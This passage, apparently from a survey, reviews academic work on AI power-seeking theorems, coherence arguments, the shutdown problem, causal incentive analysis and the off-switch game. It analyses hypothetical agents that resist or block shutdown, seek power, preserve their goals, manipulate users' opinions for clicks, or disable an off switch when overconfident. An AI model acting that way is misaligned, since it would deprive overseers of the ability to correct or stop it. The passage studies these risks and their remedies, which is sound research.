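The researchers have more ties to one another than their reference lists suggest. A project on machine intelligence at the Australian National University helped fund Steele's research, and she and Stefánsson presented their paper to a reading group on unawareness at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute in 2020. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern has worked on both awareness and probabilities for logical sentences. In *Dynamic Awareness* (2020), which cites Karni and Vierø, he acknowledges a grant from Open Philanthropy.

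## Philosophy journals on coherence and power-seeking

De Blanc assumed that his agent had a utility function. Many arguments about AI risk rest on the same assumption, justified by the claim that capable agents will come to maximize expected utility because others could exploit them if they didn't. A second claim is that most goals would give such an agent a reason to seek power, possibly at humanity's expense. Both claims come from people worried about advanced AI, and in the past few years academic philosophers have examined them in journals such as *Philosophical Studies*. Most of these philosophers think the standard arguments prove much less than their defenders wanted.

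### A money pump for incomplete preferences

The claim about exploitation rests on a coherence argument, the argument that an agent whose preferences break certain rules will accept sure losses. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, summarizes Yudkowsky's 2015 version, in which agents that don't maximize expected utility are open to sure losses, and optimization processes penalize and so eliminate such losses. Any sufficiently optimized agent would therefore behave like an expected utility maximizer. Tarsney is skeptical and cites criticism by the philosophers Elliott Thornley and Adam Bales.

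The argument works best against circular preferences, the usual target of money pumps, and is weaker against incomplete ones. Completeness is the axiom that, between any two options, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent. Suppose a woman cannot rank a job in Paris (A) against a job in Rome (B). She prefers the Paris job with an extra $1,000 a year (A+) to A, but she cannot rank A+ against B either. She isn't indifferent between A and B, because if she were, she would prefer A+ to B.

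1. She has A+. Someone offers her B in exchange, and she accepts, since she doesn't prefer A+ to B.
2. The same person offers her A in exchange for B, and she accepts, since she doesn't prefer B to A.

She ended up with the Paris job at the lower salary, although she started with the higher salary and never made a swap she thought was for the worse.

But her preferences only permit each swap, whereas someone with circular preferences wants to make each trade. She can also protect herself by never choosing an option worse than one she has already turned down. Once she has given up A+, this rule forbids A, so she stops at B, which she does not consider worse than A+. The rule works even if she doesn't foresee the second offer.

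The rule doesn't make her miss out on improvements either, provided that her preferences are transitive. Suppose someone offers her an option better than the one she has but worse than one she turned down earlier. The option she has must then also be worse than the one she turned down, so she must already have broken the rule.

The rule's main drawback is that it makes her choices depend on her past. If two people with the same preferences both have B and are offered A, but only one of them previously had A+, the rule allows only the other to accept. Many decision theorists think options no longer available should not matter, and expected utility maximizers in Tarsney's model choose without regard to their past choices. The rule resembles a mild form of McClennen's resolute choice, so people who think it is irrational to stick to an old plan are likely to dislike the rule too.

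She also has to remember a growing list of options she has turned down. After giving up A+ for B, she acts as if she preferred B to A. After enough trades, she may act in many situations as if her preferences were complete. This would partly rescue the prediction that capable agents resemble expected utility maximizers, although her apparent preferences would depend on the order of the offers she received.

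The argument that training will complete an agent's preferences because incomplete ones can be exploited is also weak. Training can only penalize losses that happen during training, so an agent that never receives the two offers above in training will not learn to avoid the losses they cause. An agent that does receive them could learn the rule without completing its preferences.

Even if the coherence argument succeeded, we could predict very little from it alone. Gallow (2024) proves in *Instrumental divergence* that if an agent can care about which act it performs, then for any act available to it, infinitely many sets of desires would make that act better than all the others. To predict what an expected utility maximizer will do, we also need to know something about its goals.

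### Why most rewards favor staying switched on

The claim about power is meant to hold despite this ignorance. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that some means are useful for a very wide range of ends, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them whatever they ultimately want. He called this instrumental convergence. His examples were surviving, keeping one's goals, improving one's own thinking, developing better technology and acquiring more resources. Later writers grouped most of these together as power.

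The best-known attempt to prove something like this is *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith et al., 2019), which the machine-learning conference NeurIPS published in 2021. Andrew Critch, who had proved the bounded version of Löb's theorem at MIRI, co-wrote it. The paper uses Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning. The world has a finite number of states, the agent's actions determine (perhaps with some randomness) which state comes next, and a reward function R gives each state a number. The agent follows an optimal policy, which earns the most reward possible, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ for each step.

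They define the power of a state *s* as the agent's average ability to earn reward from there:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × the average over reward functions of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy earns starting from *s*. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent cannot influence the reward for the state it is already in, and the factor in front turns the total into an average per step. Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has been shut down stays in one state forever and can expect 1/2 per step. An agent that can settle in either of two states will pick the one with the higher reward, which is 2/3 on average.

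This figure depends on how we choose the random rewards, so Turner and colleagues prove their main results by taking any reward function and considering every way of reassigning its rewards to different states. An action "tends" to be optimal if it is optimal under at least as many of these reassignments as the alternative. Suppose an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward can settle in any one of ten states, one of which is shutdown, and the ten rewards are all different. Shutdown gets the highest reward in a tenth of the reassignments, and the agent avoids it in the rest.

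They apply the same reasoning to the video game Pac-Man. A player who walks into the nearest ghost ends up in a single "game over" state, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of other outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favor staying alive, even though few of them resemble the game's usual scoring.

The proofs require fairly strong assumptions. The agent must behave optimally in a finite world whose state it can observe, and the larger set of options must contain a copy of the smaller one, with the states relabeled. The shutdown result applies to agents that maximize average reward without discounting. Turner and colleagues also found an environment where, for most reward functions, seeking power in their sense wastes time. In their discussion, they conjectured but did not prove that agents would accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents".

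In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) dropped the assumptions about optimal behavior and Markov decision processes. Their results apply to any decision-making procedure that someone could redirect toward different outcomes by changing a parameter, including any that depends only on the expected utility of outcomes. This answers the objection that real systems are never optimal, but the results do not establish which parameters people will choose.

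### From useful to likely

Bostrom's thesis conflates what would help an agent with what the agent will do. Gallow points out that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take. Someone whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and acquire resources on the way.

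Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, adds that the argument for catastrophe needs a still stronger claim, that many agents would seek power to a degree that permanently disempowers humanity. He writes that money would serve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, objects to an earlier step. Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to promote a goal, and Sharadin argues that neither of the two accounts he considers supports the dangerous conclusion.

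Gallow directly tests the claim about behavior by asking which choices a superintelligent agent, Sia, is more likely to make with desires drawn at random from all possible desires. A desire function assigns each possible world a value. The expected value is the same for every world, values above and below it are equally likely, and each world's value is independent of the others.

If Sia has only two options in a single decision, she is equally likely to choose either. With three or more, she is more likely to choose options that leave less to chance, if we also assume that the values she assigns to worlds follow the same normal distribution. An act certain to bring about one world could be wonderful or terrible by her standards. An act that might bring about any of a hundred worlds has an expected value near the average, so it is rarely the best of several. In Gallow's illustration, she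 chooses among three acts that differ in this way with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%. This bias has no obvious connection to power. If Sia is a new and disruptive presence in the world, protecting her life may leave more to chance than ending it.

Gallow finds two other biases when Sia makes several choices in a row. One is that she tends to keep her current desires, as Bostrom had predicted. Suppose she can either keep them and then choose between *a* and *b*, or change them in a way that will make her choose *a*. She compares the value of changing her desires and getting *a* with the better of the two outcomes in which she keeps them. If all three values come from the same distribution, she keeps her desires two times out of three, even though she may care about the change itself.

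Sia also prefers acts that lead to more choices later. Suppose someone offers her a different prize each day for five days, and the game ends when she takes one. If the prizes' values come from the same distribution, she has only a one in five chance of taking the first. This preference seems to support Turner and colleagues, but Gallow shows that it can conflict with survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she lives. All else equal, she is more likely to play, because more of her possible plans begin that way.

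Gallow concludes that the thesis contains "some grains of truth" but is mostly false, and that the biases do not make catastrophe the default outcome. He adds that an agent can be more likely to do something without being likely to do it. For example, people asked for a number between one and a billion pick 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but hardly anyone picks either. This would not reassure Tarsney, who thinks even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power is more than enough to worry about. The biases Gallow identifies do not on their own establish a probability close to 50%.

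*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, also accepted by *Philosophical Studies*, disputes goal preservation, the one item on Bostrom's list that Gallow upholds. The paper argues that an agent is not irrational merely because it abandons its goal. While it has the goal, it can take all the necessary means, and once it has lost the goal, it no longer has a reason to take them. This is plausible for an agent whose goals simply drift, but it seems less convincing for an agent deciding whether to let someone change its goal. That agent still has the goal when it decides, and can expect to achieve less of it if it agrees.

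### What counts as a different outcome

Turner and colleagues' result depends on how finely we divide the world into states. Thorstad shows this by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can move around in but never leave. If the network is big enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so the theorem implies that most reward functions favor entering it. Yet the agent only does something harmless there, such as counting sheep.

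If a defender says that a sophisticated agent would see that the states of Dreamland are nearly identical and value them nearly equally, then the number of states no longer matters, and shutdown can't be unattractive merely because it is only one state. If the defender instead accepts that most agents would enter Dreamland, then designers have an easy way to make an agent harmless.

The best reply is probably that most goals people would give an AI system concern the outside world, which an agent can't affect while it is in Dreamland or shut down. This is a good reason to expect many agents to avoid both. But it relies on an assumption about what agents will want, and the theorem was supposed to hold without one.

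Tarsney sides with neither Gallow nor Thorstad. He wanted a more general model than Turner and colleagues had, so his agent faces a decision tree and can have any utility function over the final outcomes. He assumes only that the random process generating the utilities doesn't favor any particular outcome or rule out any range of utility functions, and that the agent almost certainly cares about something. He defines an agent's power as the set of probability distributions over outcomes that it can bring about.

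If one position gives an agent every distribution that another does, plus others, the agent can't do worse there and may do better. A randomly generated agent is therefore more likely than not to choose it. If the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose the larger set, and will accept some risk of a bad outcome to get it. General-purpose resources such as money or computing power might extend an agent's options in this way. Tarsney admits that such cases are rare in practice, since most choices open some possibilities and close others.

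An action that leaves an agent more options isn't necessarily more likely to be chosen if those options differ from the ones the alternative offers. Suppose going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 the probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), while going down lets the agent choose between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). An agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 goes up, and an agent with the opposite preference goes down. Both preferences are equally likely, so the extra option doesn't make the agent more likely to go down.

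Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. Suppose there are four outcomes. In one position, the agent can eliminate one outcome and make the other three equally likely. In another, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others.

| Agent | Expected utility of eliminating one outcome | Expected utility of raising one outcome |
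|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please wants protection from the worst outcome, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the best. A random agent's likely choice of position depends on which kind is more common, and we can't infer that from ignorance about agents' goals.

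Tarsney and Gallow disagree largely about whether an agent can care how it reaches an outcome. Tarsney argues that a dead agent can bring about only one distribution, and that a living agent could usually bring about the same one by doing nothing, so survival gives it at least as much power. Gallow treats doing nothing and being dead as different worlds, and Sia may prefer either for its own sake. He thinks real agents always face such choices, but that Turner and colleagues, like others who had proved power-seeking theorems, assumed they never arise.

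Tarsney leaves the general question open, but suggests that a random agent is no more likely to dislike seeking power than to like it. If so, these likes and dislikes would weaken the tendency to seek power without reversing it. This answer is reasonable for agents drawn at random, but it matters less for systems that people have deliberately trained to dislike seeking power.

Tarsney's results support the original worry most strongly when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Almost any expected utility maximizer would find this attractive unless pursuing it had serious downsides or the agent's prospects were already very good. In a world of many competing agents, where no agent can hope for that much power and seeking power is very risky, his theorems predict little. He also notes that one agent's power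 need not reduce another's. If five friends order a pizza and each would go along with whatever the others suggest, each has absolute power over the toppings.

### Goals that people choose

Thorstad's main objection to the theorems is that they leave out the people who design AI systems. He raises it against an early model that Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares presented at an AAAI workshop in 2016. The model divides the universe into regions made of bits. The agent wants as many bits as possible to be 1, and cares about some regions more than others. It gains a unit of energy by permanently scrambling a 1, and spends a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. It therefore scrambles bits in regions it cares about less and uses the energy to write 1s in regions it cares about more.

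In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, an agent that gives little weight to the region where humans live uses up that region's resources. Thorstad replies that designers set the weights, and that if they gave the human region a large weight, then by the same theorem the agent would send resources there. Benson-Tilsen and Soares had considered this case, and their agent would then fill the region with 1s, which is unlikely to be what the people living there want. Thorstad answers that this objection assumes human preferences are too complicated for the agent to share, a separate claim that their theorems do not support. He is right about the theorems, but his reply assumes that designers can specify what they want, which is also in dispute.

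He makes a similar objection to counting permutations of rewards. Someone who meets an old lady could help her, insult her, rob her or murder her. If we permute the moral values of these four acts, helping ranks highest in only a quarter of the cases, but nobody would conclude from this that a person with ordinary morals is likely to harm her.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, considers the obvious response that people may fail to give AI systems ordinary morals, and calls it the argument from misalignment. A system is misaligned if its goals are undesirable to humans, but Thorstad points out that this includes a system that merely cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea. The argument works only if systems care far too little about whether they disempower humanity, or care so much about something else that it outweighs this concern.

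Some systems are well known for having learned the wrong goal. One agent, rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, learned to collect keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. Thorstad thinks that such failures mostly involve very simple systems and fall far short of the misalignment that the argument requires. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumors to find a cure for cancer sooner, and it refused for the correct moral reasons.

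The refusal is weak evidence. It suggests that the model can recognize an immoral plan when asked about one, but an AI system with that ability could still act badly when it pursues a goal on its own over a long period. Thorstad himself mentions that a system with bad goals might have reason to hide them. He makes a stronger point when he says that defenders of the argument have to show how severe the misalignment will be. Tarsney partly agrees, since he does not claim that the goals of real AI systems will be close to random.

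### The shutdown problem

Thornley, one of the philosophers Tarsney cites against the coherence argument, has also worked on how to build an agent that lets people turn it off. Soares and colleagues called this the shutdown problem in 2015. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) gives three conditions for solving it. People must be able to turn the agent off safely, the agent must neither block nor cause its own shutdown, and it must pursue its goals effectively the rest of the time.

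*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) explains the setting that Thornley used in 2024, in which an agent can press a shutdown button, leave it alone or prevent anyone from pressing it. Thornley makes six assumptions about the agent, including that its preferences are transitive and don't depend on which other options are available, and that it plans by working backward from its last choice. He proves that such an agent acts on its preferences between the resulting lotteries. It will prevent shutdown if it thinks it can do more good by continuing to run, and it will press the button itself if it thinks it would do better switched off.

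Suppose the agent expects to achieve 10 units of good if it keeps running and 6 if it is shut down, and there is a 50% chance that someone will press the shutdown button. Leaving the button alone has an expected value of 8 and preventing shutdown has a value of 10, so the agent will sacrifice up to 2 units to prevent shutdown. If we swap the two values, it will sacrifice up to 2 units to press the button. Designers could try to make the values exactly equal, but the slightest change in the agent's prospects would give it a preference again.

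Thornley's proposed solution is to give up completeness. The agent would prefer achieving more to achieving less in runs of the same length, but would have no preference between a short run and a long one. Just as an extra $1,000 did not make the woman with the job offers prefer Paris to Rome, a small improvement in the agent's prospects would not make it prefer to stay on.

An agent that lacks a preference may leave the shutdown button alone, but it doesn't have to, so it needs a further rule. It could compare its options separately for each time at which shutdown might come, and reject any option that is worse than another for some of these times and better for none. Spending resources to block the button would leave the agent with less whenever shutdown came, so it would refuse to do so. The rule doesn't cover blocking that uses no resources, although resistance would nearly always take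 some time or effort.

This design makes the dispute over money pumps more important. If Yudkowsky is right that optimization removes incomplete preferences, further training could remove the feature that makes the agent safe to turn off. If an agent can avoid sure losses by remembering what it has turned down, it could be both capable and willing to accept shutdown. But as it makes more trades, the rule that protects it from exploitation also makes it behave more like an agent with complete preferences, so a designer would have to check that these trades don't gradually create a preference about shutdown. In the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot instead accepts shutdown because it is unsure what the human wants.

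### How the debate reached journals

This debate entered philosophy journals much more easily than functional decision theory did, probably mainly because academic philosophers wrote most of the papers and knew which existing questions the claims belonged to. Philosophers had long argued about whether rational preferences must be complete and whether people should stick to their earlier plans. Gallow could use this work directly, and he checks his results both for agents that stick to plans and for agents that reconsider at every step. He also makes sure the results hold under both causal and evidential decision theory, so referees did not have to take a side on Newcomb's problem.

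Gallow's and Thorstad's papers also made smaller claims than Yudkowsky and Soares did. Yudkowsky and Soares asked philosophers to accept a new theory of rational choice that depended on an unsolved problem about impossible suppositions. Gallow and Thorstad asked whether the conclusion follows in an argument that Bostrom had already published in an academic journal, *Minds and Machines*. As Tarsney observes, both papers are mainly negative. A philosopher can publish a good objection to an argument without offering a replacement for it.

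Some of the debate has taken place outside journals. Thorstad's 2024 paper was a working paper of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, and Tarsney's circulated as a preprint. Thorstad uses Gallow's results against Turner and colleagues. Tarsney replies to both Thorstad and Gallow, and names Turner and colleagues' paper as the closest precedent for his own. In the terms used earlier for uptake, these philosophers have both argued against the power-seeking theorems and built on them.

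Some of these philosophers had support from the AI safety community. Gallow wrote his paper on a fellowship from the Center for AI Safety and posted a draft on the Alignment Forum for comments. According to a post by a co-author, the paper on the timing problem grew out of a project supported by the Future Impact Group and the Global Priorities Institute, and the project's members met in a reading group led by Bales. Journal acceptance is good evidence that the arguments met philosophers' usual standards, but weaker evidence that the profession would have taken up the subject without encouragement.

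## Causal incentive analysis and assistance games at AI conferences

The power-seeking theorems are about agents with goals drawn at random. Researchers at DeepMind, Oxford and Berkeley instead worked out what a machine would have reason to do if its designer had already chosen its objective, or wanted it to learn one from a person. Much of this research appeared at the main AI conferences, which published little of MIRI's work.

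### Reading incentives off a diagram

A causal influence diagram is a graph with separate kinds of node for decisions, utilities and everything else. An arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides, and every other arrow shows a direct cause. Decision analysts had long used influence diagrams to help people make better decisions. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses them to predict what a machine-learning system will do if its designers train it to maximize a given objective.

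Everitt and colleagues' main test is for an "instrumental control incentive". An agent has this incentive on a variable X if its influence on X, considered separately from its other effects, affects its expected utility. They prove that a diagram with one decision allows such an incentive exactly when the arrows lead from the decision through X to a utility.

Their main example is a system that recommends a series of posts to a user and earns a reward for each click. Posts affect clicks directly, but they also affect the user's opinions, which creates a second path:

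posts → user's opinions → clicks

The recommender may therefore gain by changing what the user thinks. Suppose it shows two posts. A calm user clicks on an ordinary post with probability 0.5 and on an angry post with probability 0.4. But an angry post makes the user angry, and an angry user clicks on another angry post with probability 0.8. Two ordinary posts earn 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 click on average, while two angry posts earn 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, so the recommender does best by making the user angry.

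Everitt and colleagues remove the path by changing the objective. The recommender is now rewarded for the number of clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences. In the example, the model predicts 0.4 clicks for every angry post, whatever the user has already seen, so two angry posts earn 0.8 and two ordinary posts earn 1. The recommender still has an incentive to choose posts the user likes, but none to change the user's opinions. This works only if the model accurately predicts what the user would do with their original preferences. If designers trained it on clicks from people who were already angry, it would overestimate clicks on angry posts. Everitt and colleagues suggest training it to predict clicks on posts that a user sees individually.

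Without a path, there is no incentive, whatever the numbers are. A path means only that some numbers would produce an incentive, and the diagram doesn't show how strong it would be. The test also ignores side effects. If calm users preferred angry posts, the redesigned recommender would show them those posts and make them angry, even though it gained nothing from their anger. And whoever draws the diagram must already know the causal relationships.

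The same framework applies to fairness. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. They assume that race affects which school a student attends and that the school affects grades, while gender affects neither. An accurate predictor then has an incentive to respond to race, even though it is not given applicants' race, but no incentive to respond to gender. The university can remove the incentive by withholding the high school from the predictor.

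The theory went through several versions. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (2020), a workshop paper by four of the same researchers, argued that earlier criteria overstated agents' incentives. Other machine-learning researchers soon took up the improved version. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey of that field, includes a section on causal influence diagrams and uses the recommender as an example. It also describes a simulation in which a standard learning algorithm polarized users with its early recommendations so that they would click more consistently on later ones.

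### Telling agents from other systems

A diagram is misleading if its author marks the wrong things as decisions. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) therefore proposes an experimental test, which counts a system as an agent if changing the effects of its actions would change how it behaves. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

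Their example is a mouse on an icy row of three squares. It starts in the middle and chooses left or right, but slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it chooses right, and 0.3 if it chooses left. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse has time to learn this, the mouse starts choosing left, which shows that it is an agent.

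In a further experiment, the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. The mouse then stops adapting to changes in how slippery the ice is, which shows that it cared about its position only as a means of getting the cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that experiments like these recover the correct diagram under five assumptions. Two especially demanding ones are that every agent always chooses optimally, and that the experimenter can change how any variable responds to its causes, in a way that the agents can learn about.

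The definition has some odd consequences. A thermostat is not an agent, because it would keep doing the same thing if someone replaced the heater with a cooler. The thermostat together with its designers is an agent, because they would have built it differently for a cooler. Similarly, the process of training an AI system by reinforcement learning usually counts as an agent, but the finished system, which no longer learns, usually does not. Kenton and colleagues consider this an insight into where simple agents get their goals. It is less helpful to someone who has only the finished system and wants to know whether it is dangerous.

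*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), which was inspired by this work, objects that the algorithm can find an agent in one causal model and none in another that is essentially the same. It also objects to the yes-or-no verdict, and instead measures how goal-directed a system is by how well its behavior can be predicted by assuming it is pursuing a goal.

This work has closer ties to MIRI than its mathematics might suggest. Ramana Kumar earlier wrote *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* with Fallenstein. Kenton and colleagues cite Scott Garrabrant's idea that agents are ways for the future to influence the past, and say that their definition matches it closely. In their diagram of the mouse example, an arrow runs from the rule that places the cheese back to the rule by which the mouse chooses.

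### What capable agents must have learned

An agent that adapts well to change seems to need some knowledge of how the world works. Richens and Everitt (2024) turn this idea into a theorem in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. Their agent is told how its environment has changed and then makes one decision, and it must do well under any of a large number of possible changes. They prove that anyone who knew how the agent would act after each change could work out a causal model of everything that affects its utility.

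The method is to find the point at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose an agent earns a point for guessing correctly whether a patient is ill, and we want to use its guesses to learn how common the illness is. We tell it that doctors have cured a fraction *m* of the sick, chosen at random, and increase *m* until it switches from guessing "ill" to guessing "healthy". An optimal guesser switches when half the patients are still ill. If it switches at *m* = 0.375, the original proportion *p* of ill patients satisfies (1 − 0.375) × *p* = 0.5, so *p* is 0.8. We can also find out what causes the illness by changing other variables and checking whether the switching point moves.

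The theorem has exceptions for environments with very finely tuned parameters. If the agent is imperfect, the model we recover has errors roughly proportional to the utility the agent loses, and it may miss weak causes. The assumptions are also stronger than the title suggests. The agent has to cope with changes to every variable in the environment, and its decision must not affect the environment, which fits a doctor making a diagnosis but not a robot moving around a room.

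Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, which the machine-learning conference ICML published, cover agents that act repeatedly. The agent can see the whole state of an environment that has finitely many states, never changes its rules, and lets the agent get from any state to any other. People give it goals made up of as many as *n* sub-goals in sequence. For each one, its probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible probability. If *P* is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the agent's choices determine an estimate of *P* with an error no larger than

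√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

When *P* = 0.5, the error is at most 0.1 for an agent that handles 51 sub-goals perfectly, and at most 0.05 for one that handles 201 perfectly. The error is also at most 0.1 for an agent that can handle 101 sub-goals but succeeds only half as often as possible.

The proof uses goals that the agent can achieve in either of two ways. Suppose a robot can press a button that turns on a light with unknown probability. We ask it to press the button 100 times, and let it choose at the start whether to aim for the light to turn on more than *k* times or at most *k* times. If it prefers "more than *k*" until *k* reaches 70, the probability is about 0.7.

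However, Richens and colleagues prove that an optimal agent that cares only about the next step need not have learned any of these probabilities. They also tested their method on agents trained in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the method still recovered the environment with a low average error.

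The theorem shows only that the model can be worked out from the agent's choices, which is the limited sense of "contain" in the title. Richens and colleagues say it does not show that the agent uses the model to plan. A huge table listing a good action for every situation and goal would also satisfy the theorem. Still, the result is more informative than the classical theorems on expected utility, which can be used to assign beliefs to an agent that acts at random, because the recovered model has to match the real environment.

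It also improves on the "good regulator theorem" of 1970. According to that theorem's title, every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system, but the theorem allows the "model" to be trivial, such as a rule that always takes the same action. Both papers by Richens and his co-authors cite John Wentworth for this criticism, which he made in an Alignment Forum post. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) cites both theorems and a new paper on world models co-written by the agent foundations researcher Alex Altair.

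### Assistance games

In an assistance game, a machine pursues a human's goal that it must learn from the human, whereas in the diagrams above the objective is already specified. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presented the original version at the conference NeurIPS. A human and a robot act in the same environment, and both receive the human's reward. The human knows a parameter θ that determines the reward, while the robot knows only how likely each value of θ is. In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a machine infers what a person wants by watching her, and assumes that she acts as if it were not there. In an assistance game, she can also teach the robot, and it can ask her questions.

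Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors use office supplies to illustrate the difference between acting as if the robot weren't there and teaching it. A woman values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ. She makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose every value of θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand, and her θ is 0.49. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would conclude that θ is below 0.5, take its average value to be 0.25, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she instead makes one of each, her own items are worth 0.02 less, but a robot that understands this as a sign that she likes both about equally will make 50 of each. Those are worth 50 to her, 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

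"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" proves that finding the best pair of strategies for the human and the robot reduces to a standard problem for a single agent with incomplete information. This problem can still be very hard, but it is far easier than the general problem for two agents with different information, and researchers already had algorithms for it.

### The off-switch game

The off-switch game applies the same idea to a question that MIRI had raised. In 2015, Soares and colleagues tried to design a utility function that would make an agent accept shutdown, but at best they could make it indifferent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the robot uncertain about what the human wants, which gave it an incentive to keep the off switch working.

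The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait while the human decides whether to stop it. Suppose the robot thinks its action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits and the human knows what is good for her, she allows the action only when it is worth +10, so waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. This is 4 more than the robot can expect from acting at once.

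The reasoning depends on her choice carrying information about whether the action is good. If lightning were equally likely to switch the robot off whether the action was good or bad, the robot would do better to protect itself. The reasoning also depends on how often she chooses wrongly. If she does so with probability *e*, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e*, so the robot should act without her if *e* is above 0.4.

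| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a human who never errs | Error rate above which the robot stops waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

With these payoffs, a robot that favors acting will wait only if the human is less likely than the robot to be wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also model a more realistic human, who errs mostly when little is at stake, but find the same tradeoff. They don't think a robot should always defer, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, for example, should not give the child an off switch.

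### When the robot stops waiting

The most serious objection is that the robot's uncertainty may disappear. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if the robot has another source of information about what the human wants, it may disable the switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide for itself. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies a version in which the human and the robot each see only part of the situation. A robot that knows everything the human knows has no incentive to defer to her. Counterintuitively, giving the human more information makes the robot defer less in some cases.

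Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not fully accept the reply that a machine that knows what people want will do it and so never need to be switched off. Even a robot that knows a person's values exactly may lack a fact about the world that she has, and do something she knows would be disastrous. This gives the robot a reason to wait, provided it realizes that she may know something it doesn't.

The reply also fails if the robot's model is wrong. Suppose an action is worth −10, but a faulty model makes the robot 99.9% sure that it is worth +10, and the human makes the wrong choice only 1% of the time. The robot calculates that acting at once is worth 9.98 and waiting is worth 9.89, so it disables the off switch and takes the action, which the human would almost certainly have stopped. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left misspecified models to future work. They advise designers to represent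 uncertainty accurately, since an overconfident robot is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective. The advice is sensible, but people most need an off switch when designers have failed to follow it.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) summarizes a later paper by Smitha Milli and three of the original authors as arguing that perfect obedience has a drawback, since an agent with a good model of what an imperfect human wants can serve her better than one that follows her literal orders. Thornley's proposal from the previous section avoids the difficulty about uncertainty. His agent accepts shutdown because it has no preference about how long it runs.

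Researchers have further revised the off-switch game to meet game theorists' standards. Wängberg and colleagues' fuller version grew out of a MIRI-supported workshop. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) describes their version as more rigorous but artificial, because the robot no longer learns what the human wants. It proposes another version, in which the human's behavior signals her preferences to the robot.

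### Rewards as incomplete contracts

Assistance games resemble the economist's principal–agent problem, except that the robot has no interests of its own. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) develops the comparison. Gillian Hadfield, who was a professor of law and economics, co-wrote the paper, but it appeared at a 2019 conference on AI, ethics and society rather than in an economics journal.

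Nobody can write a contract that says what an employee receives for every action in every situation, because people can't foresee everything, drafting takes effort, and courts can't check every fact. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that designers can't write a complete reward function for similar reasons. They conclude that a wrong reward function is normal and largely unavoidable, so designers should ask which incomplete function works best, as economists do with contracts.

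Some results from economics carry over quite directly to AI. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that a strong incentive for work that can be measured can draw effort away from work that can't. A school may therefore do better to pay teachers a fixed salary than to pay them for test scores, which encourages teaching to the test. Likewise, if a designer can easily reward a self-driving car for speed but not for being considerate to other drivers, the designer may need to weaken the reward for speed.

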